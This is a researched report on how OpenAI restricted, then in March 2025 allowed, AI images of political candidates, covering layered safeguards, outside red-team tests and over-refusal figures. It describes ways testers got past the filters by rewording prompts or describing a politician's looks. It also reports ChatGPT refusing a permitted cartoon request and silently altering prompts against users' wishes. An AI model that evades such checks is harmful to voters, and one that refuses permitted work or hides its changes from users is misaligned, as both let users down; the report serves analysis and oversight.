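# OpenAI's refusals to generate images of political candidates in the 2024 elections, and the later change of rule

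## How DALL·E 3 was kept from drawing real people

From October 2023, ChatGPT could produce images using DALL·E 3, a separate OpenAI model that turns written descriptions into pictures. OpenAI set up both systems to decline requests for pictures of real people, including political candidates, and kept that rule through the 2024 elections. A user who asked for a photo of Donald Trump or Kamala Harris could expect either a refusal or a picture of an unidentifiable politician. The rule lasted until March 2025, when OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures.

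OpenAI had reasons beyond elections for the rule. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, pointed to a recent rise in AI-made images of public figures, meaning people so well known that a model may be able to draw them from their name alone. OpenAI was concerned about misinformation, consent and misrepresentation. The misinformation concern was about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made images, videos or recordings that show a real person doing or saying something that did not happen. The rule was largely a precaution. OpenAI had seen no evidence of large-scale misuse of the previous model, DALL·E 2, for misinformation, but it thought the danger might grow quickly as the images became more photorealistic.

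### From request to image

When a user asked for an image, ChatGPT, which then ran on the language model GPT-4, read the request and wrote a text prompt, which was the only input the image model DALL·E 3 received.

This step was meant to improve image quality. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, explains that the captions people write for pictures on the web tend to be short, and many are wrong. The researchers therefore built a program to write long, detailed captions, and trained DALL·E 3 on a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. A model trained this way works best when the prompt resembles those long captions. Few users would bother to type that much, but GPT-4 could expand a short request into a full paragraph.

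The arrangement also let OpenAI enforce its rules before ChatGPT wrote a prompt, between ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, and after DALL·E 3 drew the image but before the user saw it. In a trial with a small group of early users, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures among more than 100,000 requests, a little under 2.6% of the total. Some appeared even though the user had not named anyone. In response, OpenAI added refusals by ChatGPT and a filter on finished images, and extended its list of blocked names.

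### The five layers

The first safeguard was ChatGPT, which could decline to write a prompt for DALL·E 3. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reproduces what appear to be the instructions ChatGPT received with every conversation. One reads "do not create images of politicians or other public figures" and tells ChatGPT to recommend other ideas instead. OpenAI has not officially confirmed the text, but ChatGPT gave the same wording to users on different accounts, so the model probably did not invent it.

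The next safeguard was a set of text classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts text or images into allowed and disallowed. OpenAI ran its existing moderation tools over the messages between the user and ChatGPT, and a message that broke the usage policy led to a refusal.

The third layer was blocklists of forbidden words and names. OpenAI compiled them using its experience with DALL·E 2 and the early trial, and extended them to cover specific public figures.

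The fourth layer, prompt rewriting, differed from the others in that the user still got a picture. ChatGPT was already rewriting requests to make them longer, and OpenAI used the same step to remove the names of public figures. In one example in the system card, the original request was for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, in a floral shirt and shorts. The rewritten prompt kept the beach, the clothes and the ukulele but replaced "Kim Jong-un" with "A political leader". In two other examples, LeBron James became "A professional basketball player" and Nelson Mandela became "a well-respected elderly black politician".

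Under the more detailed instructions that The Decoder published, ChatGPT was to make such changes silently, even if the user asked it to leave the prompt alone or misspelled the name (for example, "Barake Obema"). It was also to avoid titles that could identify the person, so a president or prime minister became a "politician". A name could stay if it would appear only as text in the picture. These instructions are somewhat at odds with the flat order not to create images of politicians, since a request for a picture of a candidate could lead to a refusal under that order but to a picture of an anonymous politician under these instructions.

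The early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a public figure whom the prompt no longer named, as OpenAI showed with the Kim Jong-un example. The fifth layer was therefore a set of classifiers, the only checks in the chain that examined the finished image, and they could block it before it reached the user.

Software developers could also use DALL·E 3 directly, outside the ChatGPT app, through an interface called an API. The safeguards there were not identical, and OpenAI warned that results could differ from those in ChatGPT. Some rewriting applied to developers' requests too. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Prompt transformation*, its Azure cloud service rewrites every DALL·E 3 request by default, and developers cannot turn this off. The guidance for this rewriting is meant to reduce requests for public figures, among other things.

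### Two tests before launch

For the first test, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write 500 prompts for images of public figures and ran them through the system. A classifier found the images that contained faces, a version of GPT-4 that can read images named the people in them, and human reviewers checked the results. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the images from the early version and in none from the launch version.

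The 2.5% figure seems low given OpenAI's remark, in the same document, that the early version could reliably draw public figures on request. This is probably because OpenAI ran the test with safeguards switched on, which presumably removed many names before the prompt reached DALL·E 3. Both results are percentages of the images produced, not of the 500 prompts, and the system card does not give the number of images. If there were 500 images, a result of zero would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%.

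The second test was closer to real use. OpenAI chose 500 of its early users' prompts that it had already found likely to produce a public figure, and ran them through the launch version. It published the results as percentages, which convert to the counts below.

| Result | Share of prompts | Number out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% | 169 |
| The image component refused | 29.0% | 145 |
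| An image showing a public figure | about 0.7% | 3 or 4 |
| An image without a public figure | about 36.5% | about 182 |

Of the 500 prompts, 314 (62.8%) were refused. The other 186 returned an image, and 3 or 4 of those images (about 2%) showed a public figure. That failure rate is still low, given that OpenAI had picked difficult prompts.

More than a third of the prompts, shown in the last row of the table, led neither to a refusal nor to an image of a public figure. In some of these cases, ChatGPT had presumably replaced a name with a generic description. In others, the user may never have asked for a particular person, since these prompts were less explicit than the synthetic ones. OpenAI did not separate the two, and it did not report how many of the 314 refusals were of requests that the rules allowed. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how often the block took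 effect, which matters when interpreting OpenAI's later estimate that ChatGPT rejected over 250,000 requests for images of five US politicians.

OpenAI ran both tests itself, more than a year before the November 2024 US election. The tests covered people famous enough for GPT-4 or a human reviewer to recognize, so the results are weak evidence of how DALL·E 3 would handle a candidate for county office. Red teamers (testers hired to find failures) still found gaps in the safeguards.

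### What OpenAI told the public

OpenAI's wording became firmer as the elections approached. Its launch post, *DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT*, said only that the company had taken steps to limit the likelihood of images of public figures. *How OpenAI is approaching 2024 worldwide elections* (OpenAI, 2024), published on 15 January 2024, said DALL·E had guardrails to "decline requests that ask for image generation of real people, including candidates". OpenAI repeated that sentence in slides for a California Senate committee that May. The published tests had covered only public figures, a much smaller group than "real people".

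The January post also barred developers from using OpenAI's models to build applications for political campaigning or lobbying, because OpenAI did not yet know how effective its tools might be at personalized persuasion. OpenAI also forbade chatbots that posed as candidates or local governments, and applications that discouraged people from voting or misled them about how to vote.

For images that DALL·E 3 did produce, the post described provenance marking, which lets others check whether an image came from an AI system. OpenAI chose the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), under which a program attaches cryptographically signed data about an image's origin to the file. Anyone with a suitable tool can read that data. The post now describes this as done, but Axios' *OpenAI unveils plans for tackling abuse ahead of 2024 elections* reported it as a plan on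 the day the post was published. According to Silicon Republic, the marking began on the web in early February and reached mobile phones by 12 February.

In a March 2024 case study for Partnership on AI, a group that publishes guidance on synthetic media, OpenAI (2024) acknowledged that taking a screenshot removes the marking data. The company was also working on a classifier to recognize DALL·E 3 images without that data. In early internal tests, the classifier was over 99% accurate on unaltered images and over 95% accurate after common changes such as cropping. But OpenAI planned to decide who could use it, so ordinary voters would not be able to check suspicious pictures with it. Refusing to generate images of candidates was a much stronger safeguard than marking or detecting them.

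On 14 May 2024, OpenAI updated the January post to endorse the *Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act* (2023), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill. The version that a Senate committee reported the next day would have made it illegal to knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated media of a candidate for federal office to influence an election or raise money. It applied to media that appear authentic and would mislead a reasonable person. It exempted satire, parody, and news reports that disclosed the doubts about the material.

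OpenAI was therefore backing a law much narrower than its own practice. The bill covered the distribution of images but not their creation, and it protected satire. ChatGPT's safeguards applied before an image was made and had no exception for satire. For example, ChatGPT removed a dictator's name from a request to show him with a ukulele, which was hardly a serious attempt to deceive. The bill died on 3 January 2025, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

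### The Munich accord

OpenAI had by then also signed an industry pledge, which technology companies announced at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) counts 20 signatories that day, and the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord* now lists 27.

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (AI Elections Accord, 2024) defines "Deceptive AI Election Content" as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key figures in an election, or that give false information about when, where and how people can vote. The signatories adopted seven broad goals and committed to eight steps "through 2024". The goal for prevention was to research,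 invest in "and/or" deploy "reasonable precautions" against deliberately deceptive content. Companies that make AI models promised to assess them for this risk and to work towards attaching machine-readable marks to realistic images. Companies that run online platforms promised to try to detect deceptive content and respond to it, with attention to satire and political expression. All the signatories promised to tell the public about their policies.

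The accord did not require companies to refuse all images of candidates. Its definition did not cover cartoons of candidates or pictures that nobody would take for real. The accord was voluntary, and even for convincing fakes the signatories promised precautions but not an outright ban. OpenAI had chosen its blanket refusal on its own, four months before the accord.

OpenAI counted the refusals towards its pledge under the AI Elections Accord, but said little about them. Senator Mark Warner had asked the accord's signatories for details, and Makanju (2024), then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, replied in a letter of 29 May 2024. The letter discussed C2PA, image detection and voter information at length but did not mention the refusals. OpenAI's entry in the accord's *Progress Update*, which covers the period to September 2024, mentions them in one sentence, listing "training our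 systems to reject requests to generate images of real people" among the company's guardrails, without figures.

Nobody outside OpenAI had a right to check its claims. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed the signatories' reports a year after the Munich accord. OpenAI was one of only six companies to respond at all three opportunities to report progress. But *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the center's review, points out that the accord had no mandatory reporting, agreed measures of progress or provision for independent audits, so the reviewers had to rely on each company's own account.

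## The 250,000 rejected requests and the outside tests of 2024

On 8 November 2024, three days after the US election, OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT had rejected "over 250,000 requests to generate DALL·E images" of leading politicians in the month before Election Day. That is about 8,000 rejections a day. The requests were for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, their running mates JD Vance and Tim Walz, and President Biden, who was no longer a candidate.

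OpenAI said in the same update that roughly 1 million ChatGPT responses that month had directed people to CanIVote.org, a voting information site. That is about four responses for every request ChatGPT rejected for a picture of one of the five.

OpenAI did not explain how it made the estimate. It gave neither the total number of image requests nor a figure for an earlier month, so nobody outside the company can tell what share of requests concerned the five politicians or whether the election increased demand. It also did not say how many people made the rejected requests. There may have been far fewer than 250,000, because someone who rewords a request after each refusal adds to the count every time. OpenAI did not estimate how many requests succeeded despite the rule, or give a count for any election outside the United States, such as the European Parliament election that June.

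The most important information missing from the 250,000 figure is what users wanted the images for. OpenAI had told ChatGPT to refuse pictures of real politicians regardless of purpose, so a birthday card featuring Harris and a fake photo of her arrest would each have counted as one rejection. Some news outlets nevertheless described all 250,000 requests as attempted deepfakes. Engadget did so in its headline, *ChatGPT rejected 250,000 election deepfake requests*, and Desmarais did so in the opening sentence of a Euronews article, *ChatGPT blocked 250,000 AI image requests of US election candidates*. OpenAI had written only of requests to generate images, and PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Rejected 250,000 Image Generation Requests of US Election Candidates* (2024) kept to that description. But OpenAI had made the mistake easy by putting the figure under the heading "Preventing deepfakes".

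In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked the signatories of the Munich accord how they had kept their promises. OpenAI's reply the following month, in a set of company emails released by the Brennan Center (2025), repeated its estimate of 250,000 rejected requests almost word for word and added no detail. The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that the reviewers took the estimate on trust.

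### Attempts to get around the safeguards

A count of refusals does not measure how often people got past them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online hate and misinformation, tested this in February 2024. Its researchers wrote 40 requests for misleading pictures and tried each one on four image generators: ChatGPT Plus (the paid version of ChatGPT), Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator, and Stability AI's DreamStudio. Half of the requests were for pictures of Trump or Biden in compromising situations, and the rest were for pictures that could support claims of election fraud or voter intimidation.

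The researchers first entered each request as written. They then spent a day learning common ways around safeguards and made five more attempts at each request, changing the wording. A tool failed on a request if either round produced an image that matched the basic idea and that at least two of three researchers found both realistic and potentially misleading.

The center published its results in March as percentages. The counts below follow from those percentages, as does DreamStudio's result for candidates.

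| Tool | Failures on 20 candidate requests | Failures on 20 voting requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 0 | 11 (55%) | 28% |
| DreamStudio | 6 (30%) | 8 (40%) | 35% |
| Image Creator | 0 | 15 (75%) | 38% |
| Midjourney | 13 (65%) | 13 (65%) | 65% |

ChatGPT Plus had the lowest overall failure rate, and it produced no misleading pictures of candidates in 20 requests. That is a small sample, though, and a tool that failed 14% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 20.

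The failure rates depend on image quality as well as safeguards. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but its images often had errors that made them unconvincing, which lowered its failure rate. Midjourney's rules also differed from OpenAI's. They forbade images meant to influence an election but included no general ban on pictures of politicians.

All 11 of ChatGPT's failures came in the second round, after the requests were reworded. In the first round, it returned only two pictures for the 40 requests, both of ballots and neither photorealistic. The reworded requests produced misleading voting scenes but no convincing pictures of Trump or Biden, probably because a request for a candidate has to identify a particular person, and several of OpenAI's safeguards checked for that. A user can describe a fake scene of election fraud in fairly innocent terms without mentioning a real person, so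 the block on real people did little to prevent that kind of election misinformation.

The center ran a second test, of only ChatGPT and Midjourney, and published the results on 5 June 2024. Midjourney had by then announced that it would block pictures of Biden and Trump. The researchers tried to make misleading images of both men and of four European leaders: Olaf Scholz, Emmanuel Macron, Donald Tusk and Ursula von der Leyen. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI election misinformation* (2024) gives a failure rate of 3.3% for ChatGPT and 40% for Midjourney.

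For Biden and Trump alone, Midjourney failed in 50% of cases, not much better than its 65% failure rate on candidates before it announced the ban, although the two tests are not strictly comparable. Trivial changes to the prompt or descriptions of a politician's appearance sometimes got past the ban. OpenAI's red teamers had found in 2023 that hints about a person's identity could also work on DALL·E 3. ChatGPT's low failure rate suggests that its extra safeguards caught most such attempts, but not all.

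### The Princeton audit

The center's researchers tried to break the safeguards with requests designed to mislead. In *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms' Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025) instead based their requests on ordinary political news and repeated them for months to see whether the companies' behavior changed as the vote approached.

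The three Princeton researchers collected headlines from 31 news sites of high and low quality between May and July 2024. They chose eight politicians: the five in OpenAI's estimate, plus Josh Shapiro, Mark Kelly and Andy Beshear, whom the press then considered possible running mates for Harris. They used 25 headlines for each politician. When a politician had too few, the researchers took headlines about the party's presidential candidate and swapped the name. They made all 25 of Walz's headlines this way.

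The language model GPT-4o then turned each of the 200 headlines into a prompt for a photograph, keeping the politician's name, and wrote a second version with slightly different wording. The researchers sent these 400 prompts to three companies' APIs every week for 18 weeks, from 4 August to 30 November, so each company received 7,200 requests. OpenAI blocked 1,227 of them (17%) and Stability AI blocked 1,063 (15%). StarryAI, a less well-known, art-focused service, blocked none.

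The 17% understates how much OpenAI enforced its rule, because the API also rewrote prompts before passing them to DALL·E 3, usually removing the politician's name. It returned the new text along with the picture, so the researchers could check it for names. Every original prompt named a politician, but only 1% of the rewritten ones did, and most of those treated "Vance" as a first name, as in "a man named Vance".

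The rest of the request mostly stayed the same. In one example, Tim Walz became "a Caucasian male politician" but was still campaigning among lively crowds. The researchers also scored how closely the rewritten prompts matched the originals in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. The average was at least 0.92 in every period.

Blocking and rewriting together kept the politician's name from DALL·E 3 in about 99% of cases, and rewriting accounted for most of these. Greene and colleagues concluded that it had "effectively limited the model's utility for generating political deepfakes" in their study. But they based this on the text of the prompts and did not measure how often the finished pictures still resembled the politician.

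OpenAI blocked prompts inconsistently. Of the prompts it blocked at least once, it blocked about 82% in fewer than half of the 18 weeks. The only prompt it blocked every week came from a Newsmax headline accusing Harris of staging a coup against Biden. OpenAI and Stability AI rarely blocked the same prompts.

Small changes in wording also affected whether OpenAI blocked a prompt. Greene and colleagues report that when OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the other only 25% of the time. This seems too low given their other figures. The two versions made 3,600 pairs over the 18 weeks, and OpenAI treated both versions alike in 80% of them. With 1,227 blocks in total, OpenAI must have blocked the other version about 40% of the time. The 25% seems to be the share of pairs with both versions blocked, among pairs with at least one block. Either way, a user who reworded a blocked request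 had a better than even chance of getting a picture, though very probably one made from a prompt without the politician's name.

Greene and colleagues think this inconsistency probably arose because the rewriting changed the text of the prompts. Stability AI, which did not remove names, nearly always treated the two versions alike.

OpenAI's weekly blocking rate did not change noticeably as the election approached, generally staying between 15% and 20%. OpenAI blocked 14.5% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 14% of prompts about other politicians. Both rates are below the overall 17%, so the second group presumably leaves out Biden. OpenAI blocked prompts about him more often, and by subtraction the rate would be about 36%.

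Stability AI, by contrast, blocked almost nothing until late October. Two weeks before the vote, its block rate jumped to about 64%, 85 times the previous week's rate, and it stayed high until two weeks after the election. During the jump, it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the tickets and 31.5% of other prompts. A researcher who tested its API in mid-October would have reached almost the opposite conclusion from one who tested it a week or so later. The center's tests were run in the first half of the year, so they too may not reflect how the tools behaved at other times.

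Greene and colleagues found no clear change in Stability AI's policy that would explain the jump. In its reply to the Brennan Center, Stability AI said it had added classifiers to its API to catch prompts for deceptive election content and had created a way to stylize pictures of politicians. It did not say when it introduced either measure, so they are only a possible explanation.

The audit's prompts came from news stories of the summer, so many were out of date by November. The researchers did not test the ChatGPT app, where OpenAI's safeguards could differ from those in the API. Microsoft, which invested in OpenAI and sells access to its models, supported the project, although the findings about blocking are not favorable to OpenAI.

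### How the findings fit together

The center never got a convincing picture of a candidate out of ChatGPT in its first test, while the Princeton researchers got a picture of some kind for 83% of their requests. These results are compatible because the two groups counted different things. If OpenAI's system removed Trump's name and drew an anonymous politician, the picture would have counted toward the Princeton researchers' 83% but not as a failure in the center's test.

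OpenAI's estimate of 250,000 counts rejected requests. If ChatGPT also answered some requests by silently replacing the name, the estimate presumably excludes them and so understates the demand for pictures of the five politicians. This is an inference, since OpenAI has not said how it defined a rejection or how often the app rewrote names during the campaign.

If the app had refused 17% of such requests, as the API did, then 250,000 rejections would imply about 1.5 million requests. If it had refused 62.8%, as in OpenAI's 2023 test with prompts from early users, the total would be about 400,000. These figures are illustrations, not estimates, because ChatGPT users' requests in October 2024 probably differed from both sets of test prompts.

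The evidence about the app itself is mixed. The instructions that The Decoder published in 2023 called for both refusals and silent rewriting. In the first round of the center's February test, ChatGPT returned no pictures for the 20 requests that named Trump or Biden, which suggests that it usually refused direct requests, at least for compromising scenes. In the second round, it apparently returned some pictures for reworded requests about the two men, but the researchers counted none as misleading images of them. The true number of requests was therefore probably higher than 250,000, but perhaps not several times higher.

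None of this shows how many of the users meant to deceive anyone. In its November update, OpenAI separately reported that it had not seen any covert influence operation aimed at the US election use its models to attract viral engagement or build a lasting audience. That finding concerns organized campaigns and covers text as well as images. It does not show why people made the 250,000 rejected requests or whether the refusals made a difference.

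Even if every user had wanted a deepfake, the figure would not show that 250,000 were prevented, because users could turn to other tools. These included openly released models that people can run on their own computers with few or no safeguards. Greene and colleagues argue that the rules of commercial services still matter, because most misleading political content on social media comes from ordinary users, who often lack the skill or hardware to run such models. But those users could also try other commercial services. Someone whose request ChatGPT refused in early October 2024 could have sent it to StarryAI, which blocked no prompts in the audit and showed no sign of removing politicians' names.

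## Why OpenAI allowed images of public figures in March 2025

On 25 March 2025, OpenAI dropped its rule against generating images of public figures, less than five months after publishing its estimate that ChatGPT had rejected 250,000 requests under that rule. That day it began replacing DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with GPT-4o image generation, which is built into ChatGPT's own model. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) that "we are not blocking the capability to generate adult public figures". A user could now ask for Donald Trump by name and, in principle, get a recognizable picture of him.

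OpenAI would still try to block photorealistic pictures of public figures who were minors, along with any picture that broke its policies on violence, hateful imagery, erotic content or instructions for illegal activities. Those policies generally allowed some exceptions, though, such as violence in fiction and art, and hate symbols in critical or educational contexts. Public figures could also opt out of having ChatGPT draw them.

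The new generator also made some of the old safeguards less useful. DALL·E 3 accepted only written prompts, so OpenAI could keep a politician out of most images by removing the name from the prompt. GPT-4o could also edit uploaded photos, so a user could get an image of a candidate without typing the name. OpenAI decided to apply the safeguards it had built for editing realistic photos of people to requests that named public figures as well.

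### From blocking people to judging pictures

OpenAI placed checks at three points. The chat model could refuse to start the image generator. If it didn't refuse, classifiers examined the user's text and any uploaded images, and could block the request before the generator drew anything. OpenAI then checked the finished picture with more classifiers and a "safety-focused reasoning monitor", a model trained to judge whether text and images follow the company's content policies. In its launch post, *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025), OpenAI said it had trained a reasoning model to work directly from human-written rules, and had used it during development to find ambiguities in those rules.

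The sequence resembles the one for DALL·E 3, although OpenAI no longer listed prompt rewriting among the safeguards. The larger difference is that the new checks had to classify what a picture showed a public figure doing. The earlier checks had to detect whether a request or picture identified a public figure, which a list of names or a face-matching program can often do.

A birthday card featuring Kamala Harris should pass such a check, and a photorealistic picture of her being tortured should fail. A fake photo of her arrest is harder to judge. It may contain no sex, gore or hate symbols, and whether it deceives anyone depends largely on how the user presents it later. OpenAI acknowledged a similar problem with bullying, where only the target might recognize a picture as abusive. A program that checks only the request and the picture lacks the information to judge such cases.

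### The trade-off in numbers

OpenAI tested the new system first with only the checks on prompts and finished images, and then with refusals by the chat model added. It measured how often the system avoided output that broke the rules and how often it fulfilled requests that the rules allowed.

The test prompts came from three sources. Outside red teamers tried to get around the safeguards, and OpenAI turned thousands of their conversations into automated tests. It generated thousands more conversations by machine and assembled a third set of written prompts to reflect real use.

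| Source of prompts | Chat model refusals | No violating output | Allowed requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | Off | 95.5% | 94.1% |
| Outside testers | On | 97.1% | 85.6% |
| Generated by machine | Off | 96.9% | 89.9% |
| Generated by machine | On | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| Real-world scenarios | Off | 92.9% | 99.6% |
| Real-world scenarios | On | 93.2% | 99.3% |

On the outside testers' prompts, chat refusals cut violating output by about a third, from 4.5% to 2.9%, but more than doubled over-refusal (declining requests that the rules allow), from 5.9% to 14.4%. On the real-world prompts, both figures changed by only 0.3 percentage points, so the chat model wrongly refused many more requests mainly on the kind of difficult prompts that testers write. Oddly, the real-world prompts led to more violating output than the testers' deliberate attacks did, and OpenAI did not explain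 why.

These results do not measure what OpenAI gained by lifting the block on public figures. Refusing to draw Harris on a birthday card followed the DALL·E 3 rule, so it would not have counted as over-refusal until the rule changed on 25 March. The results also do not measure the added risk, because a convincing fake photo of a candidate would count as a violation only if OpenAI's policies forbade it.

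OpenAI published no results specific to public figures or elections in the addendum. It gave separate scores for erotic content, for violent, abusive or hateful imagery, and for illicit instructions, and it tested for demographic bias. For DALL·E 3, it had published two tests on public figures. A comparable test of the new generator might have requested realistic but false scenes involving candidates and counted how many the system produced. Without such a test, outsiders could not tell how well the new checks would replace the old block in an election.

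### Jang's case for the change

In the addendum, OpenAI justified the change by saying that pictures of public figures can be valuable in education, history, satire and political speech. Joanne Jang, who led work on model behavior at the company, gave a fuller defense that week in a personal post, *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). Jang described a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to a more precise approach aimed at preventing real-world harm.

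Jang argued that employees of an AI lab should not be "the arbiters" of what people may create, because their perspectives are limited and after each launch they discover uses they had not thought of. Jang also thought that everyday benefits get too little weight in safety discussions. OpenAI's staff often wondered whether anyone really needed better memes when the same memes could hurt people. Jang considered that question flawed because small pleasures should not have to be justified against hypothetical worst cases.

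The remaining argument was that people notice when someone misuses a picture, but not when a refusal prevents a useful or funny one. Jang mentioned that some people call these unnoticed losses "invisible graveyards".

Jang wanted the policy on public figures to treat everyone equally, whatever their status. OpenAI did not want to decide who was "important enough" for protection, so it created an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. Jang expected some people to accuse the company of lowering its safety standards, and said this was unfair to the team's research and debates. Better technical tools had also made the looser policy possible.

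The point about unseen losses fits the 2024 rule well, since at least some of the 250,000 rejected requests were presumably harmless. But Jang did not estimate how many.

The argument about arbiters is less persuasive, because OpenAI kept making such decisions. In the same addendum, OpenAI described refusing requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, which it called a conservative approach. It therefore still protected a living illustrator's style by default when it had just stopped protecting a candidate's face that way. Jang was arguing for narrower rules, so keeping some rules is consistent with the argument, but the argument does not explain why OpenAI drew the line there.

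Jang did not discuss elections, where the general argument against worst-case thinking is harder to make. People can usually correct a false picture of a celebrity in time to limit the damage, but a fake that spreads the night before a vote may influence voters before anyone corrects it.

### The opt-out and its critics

An opt-out puts the burden on the person depicted, who has to know about it and act. Three days after the launch, BGR's *ChatGPT celebrity deepfakes are going viral* (2025) complained that OpenAI had not explained where or how to opt out, and had not announced the opt-out list before releasing the generator. Jang defended the opt-out on the grounds that automatic protection would require OpenAI to decide who deserved it. That argument does not excuse the lack of instructions, but by 22 July 2025 OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) linked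 to a form for public figures.

The same page forbids users from editing a picture of a real person without that person's explicit consent. A user therefore needed a candidate's consent to alter an existing photo, but could have ChatGPT draw a new picture from the candidate's name unless the candidate had opted out.

There is little evidence that politicians used the opt-out form. At launch, the software developer Simon Willison wondered whether there would be a "stampede" of public figures opting out. On 10 April, Kieran Lindsay wrote for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) that Australian politicians seemed either to have decided against using the form or not to know about it. Lindsay did not explain the basis for this impression. OpenAI's policy page does not give the number of people who have opted out or describe how the company handles requests.

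A refusal also does not show that someone has opted out. After the rule changed, a writer for GZERO Media asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Trump, and it replied that it could not create or edit images of real people, including public figures. That wording reflects the old general rule and does not suggest that Trump had opted out. The older image generator might have been responsible, since Willison noted that OpenAI was introducing the new one gradually and that the app did not show which one it was using. But the writer had just turned a self-portrait into a cartoon, which suggests that the new generator was in use and that the chat model refused a request the new rule allowed.

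Even if every politician knew about the opt-out form, it would protect only candidates' likenesses. Voters who could be deceived by a fake photo have no say in whether a candidate opts out. Some candidates might even welcome a flattering fake, such as a picture of themselves in front of a huge crowd that never gathered.

OpenAI relied on other measures to protect voters. Its policy forbids users from misleading people with images or hiding the use of AI, and every picture from the new generator carried C2PA data about its origin. Both measures help, but a user who wants to deceive people can ignore the policy and remove the data by taking a screenshot. BGR also objected that the pictures had no visible watermark.

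BGR was also unimpressed by the appeal to satire. It argued that cartoonists never needed ChatGPT to mock politicians, and that readers recognize a cartoon as satire, whereas the new generator could make pictures that look like news photos. One reply is that satire can depend on realism. OpenAI's launch examples included a prompt for a paparazzi-style photo of Karl Marx hurrying through a mall parking lot with bags of luxury goods, and the joke works because the picture looks like a tabloid photo. Nobody will mistake it for real, because Marx died in 1883, but a similar picture of a living candidate might have no such clue. OpenAI could have allowed cartoons of candidates while still blocking realistic pictures of them, but in March 2025 it did not.

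### Competition and political pressure

Jang attributed the new policy to lessons from earlier launches. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested other motives: competition from companies with looser rules and political pressure on AI companies to be "less woke". The obvious competitor was Elon Musk's xAI, whose chatbot Grok had produced realistic fake pictures of Trump, Harris and Biden during the 2024 campaign, before xAI appeared to add some restrictions, according to CTV News' *Elon Musk's AI photo tool is generating realistic, fake images*. By the time OpenAI changed its rule, Grok 3 had almost no restrictions on images, according to The Decoder.

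As for political pressure, Lindsay's article for UTS mentions that Jim Jordan, a Republican congressman, had asked AI companies for any correspondence suggesting that the Biden administration had pushed them to censor speech. OpenAI had also revised the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, to encourage more engagement with controversial topics. The change for images was therefore part of a wider shift, which is consistent with Jang's account, but the same outside pressures could have caused the whole shift.

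No public document shows which motive mattered most. Jang's arguments could still be right if the motive was commercial, but readers would then have a reason to look for evidence behind them. OpenAI published no such evidence about elections.

### A stricter rule for video

OpenAI took a different approach to video when it released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, on 30 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), users could not create videos of public figures from text, and the system blocked real people unless they had consented through a feature then called "cameo". Sora therefore required a candidate's consent, whereas ChatGPT allowed pictures of candidates unless they opted out.

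In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), OpenAI said it had made Sora's policies stricter than those for images because Sora was more realistic and added motion and audio. This distinction is reasonable but only one of degree, and Jang's objections to acting as an arbiter and to focusing on the worst case apply to video as well. OpenAI had also cited growing photorealism as a reason for caution when it launched DALL·E 3, yet it loosened the rule for images when it released a more capable generator. The Sora decision is also some evidence against a purely commercial explanation for the image rule change, since competition had not pushed OpenAI to loosen its rules everywhere.

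The consent rule did not protect historical figures in the same way. In October, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and the estate of Martin Luther King Jr. had issued a joint statement after users made disrespectful videos of him. OpenAI acknowledged free speech interests in depicting historical figures but held that public figures and their families have the final say over their likeness. Estates could ask OpenAI to keep a person's likeness out of cameos. Some talent agencies sent Sora opt-out notices for living entertainers they represent, according to TheWrap's *Protecting Your Likeness From AI*, but few candidates for local office have anyone to do this for them.

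OpenAI also tested Sora 2 on a political category that it had not reported for images. The safeguards caught 95.5% of "violative political persuasion" and allowed 98.7% of acceptable material. OpenAI did not define the category, so it is unclear whether it included fake footage of candidates. According to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026), the block on public figures was still in force in March 2026. The company closed Sora about a month later.

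### Whether OpenAI broke a promise

OpenAI's statements in 2024 contain no promise to keep refusing requests for pictures of candidates. In its January post and its slides for California senators, OpenAI described DALL·E's guardrails in the present tense, without saying how long they would last. In the post, which was about preparations for the 2024 elections, OpenAI also said "we will keep evolving our approach" as it learned how people used its tools.

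The commitments in the AI Elections Accord, announced in Munich, ran only "through 2024" and never included a ban on depicting candidates. The new rule might have been compatible with the accord even in 2024, depending on how well OpenAI's remaining safeguards prevented deceptive pictures.

OpenAI therefore broke no explicit commitment, but its November 2024 update gave people some reason to expect the refusals to continue. The update described refusals to depict real people, including politicians, as "especially important in an elections context" and as a key part of OpenAI's wider efforts against deceptive use. Less than five months later, OpenAI lifted the block on public figures without explaining why refusals had become less important in elections or what would replace them. It is fair to criticize OpenAI for this reversal and for publishing no evidence on its consequences for voters.

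### The Canadian election of April 2025

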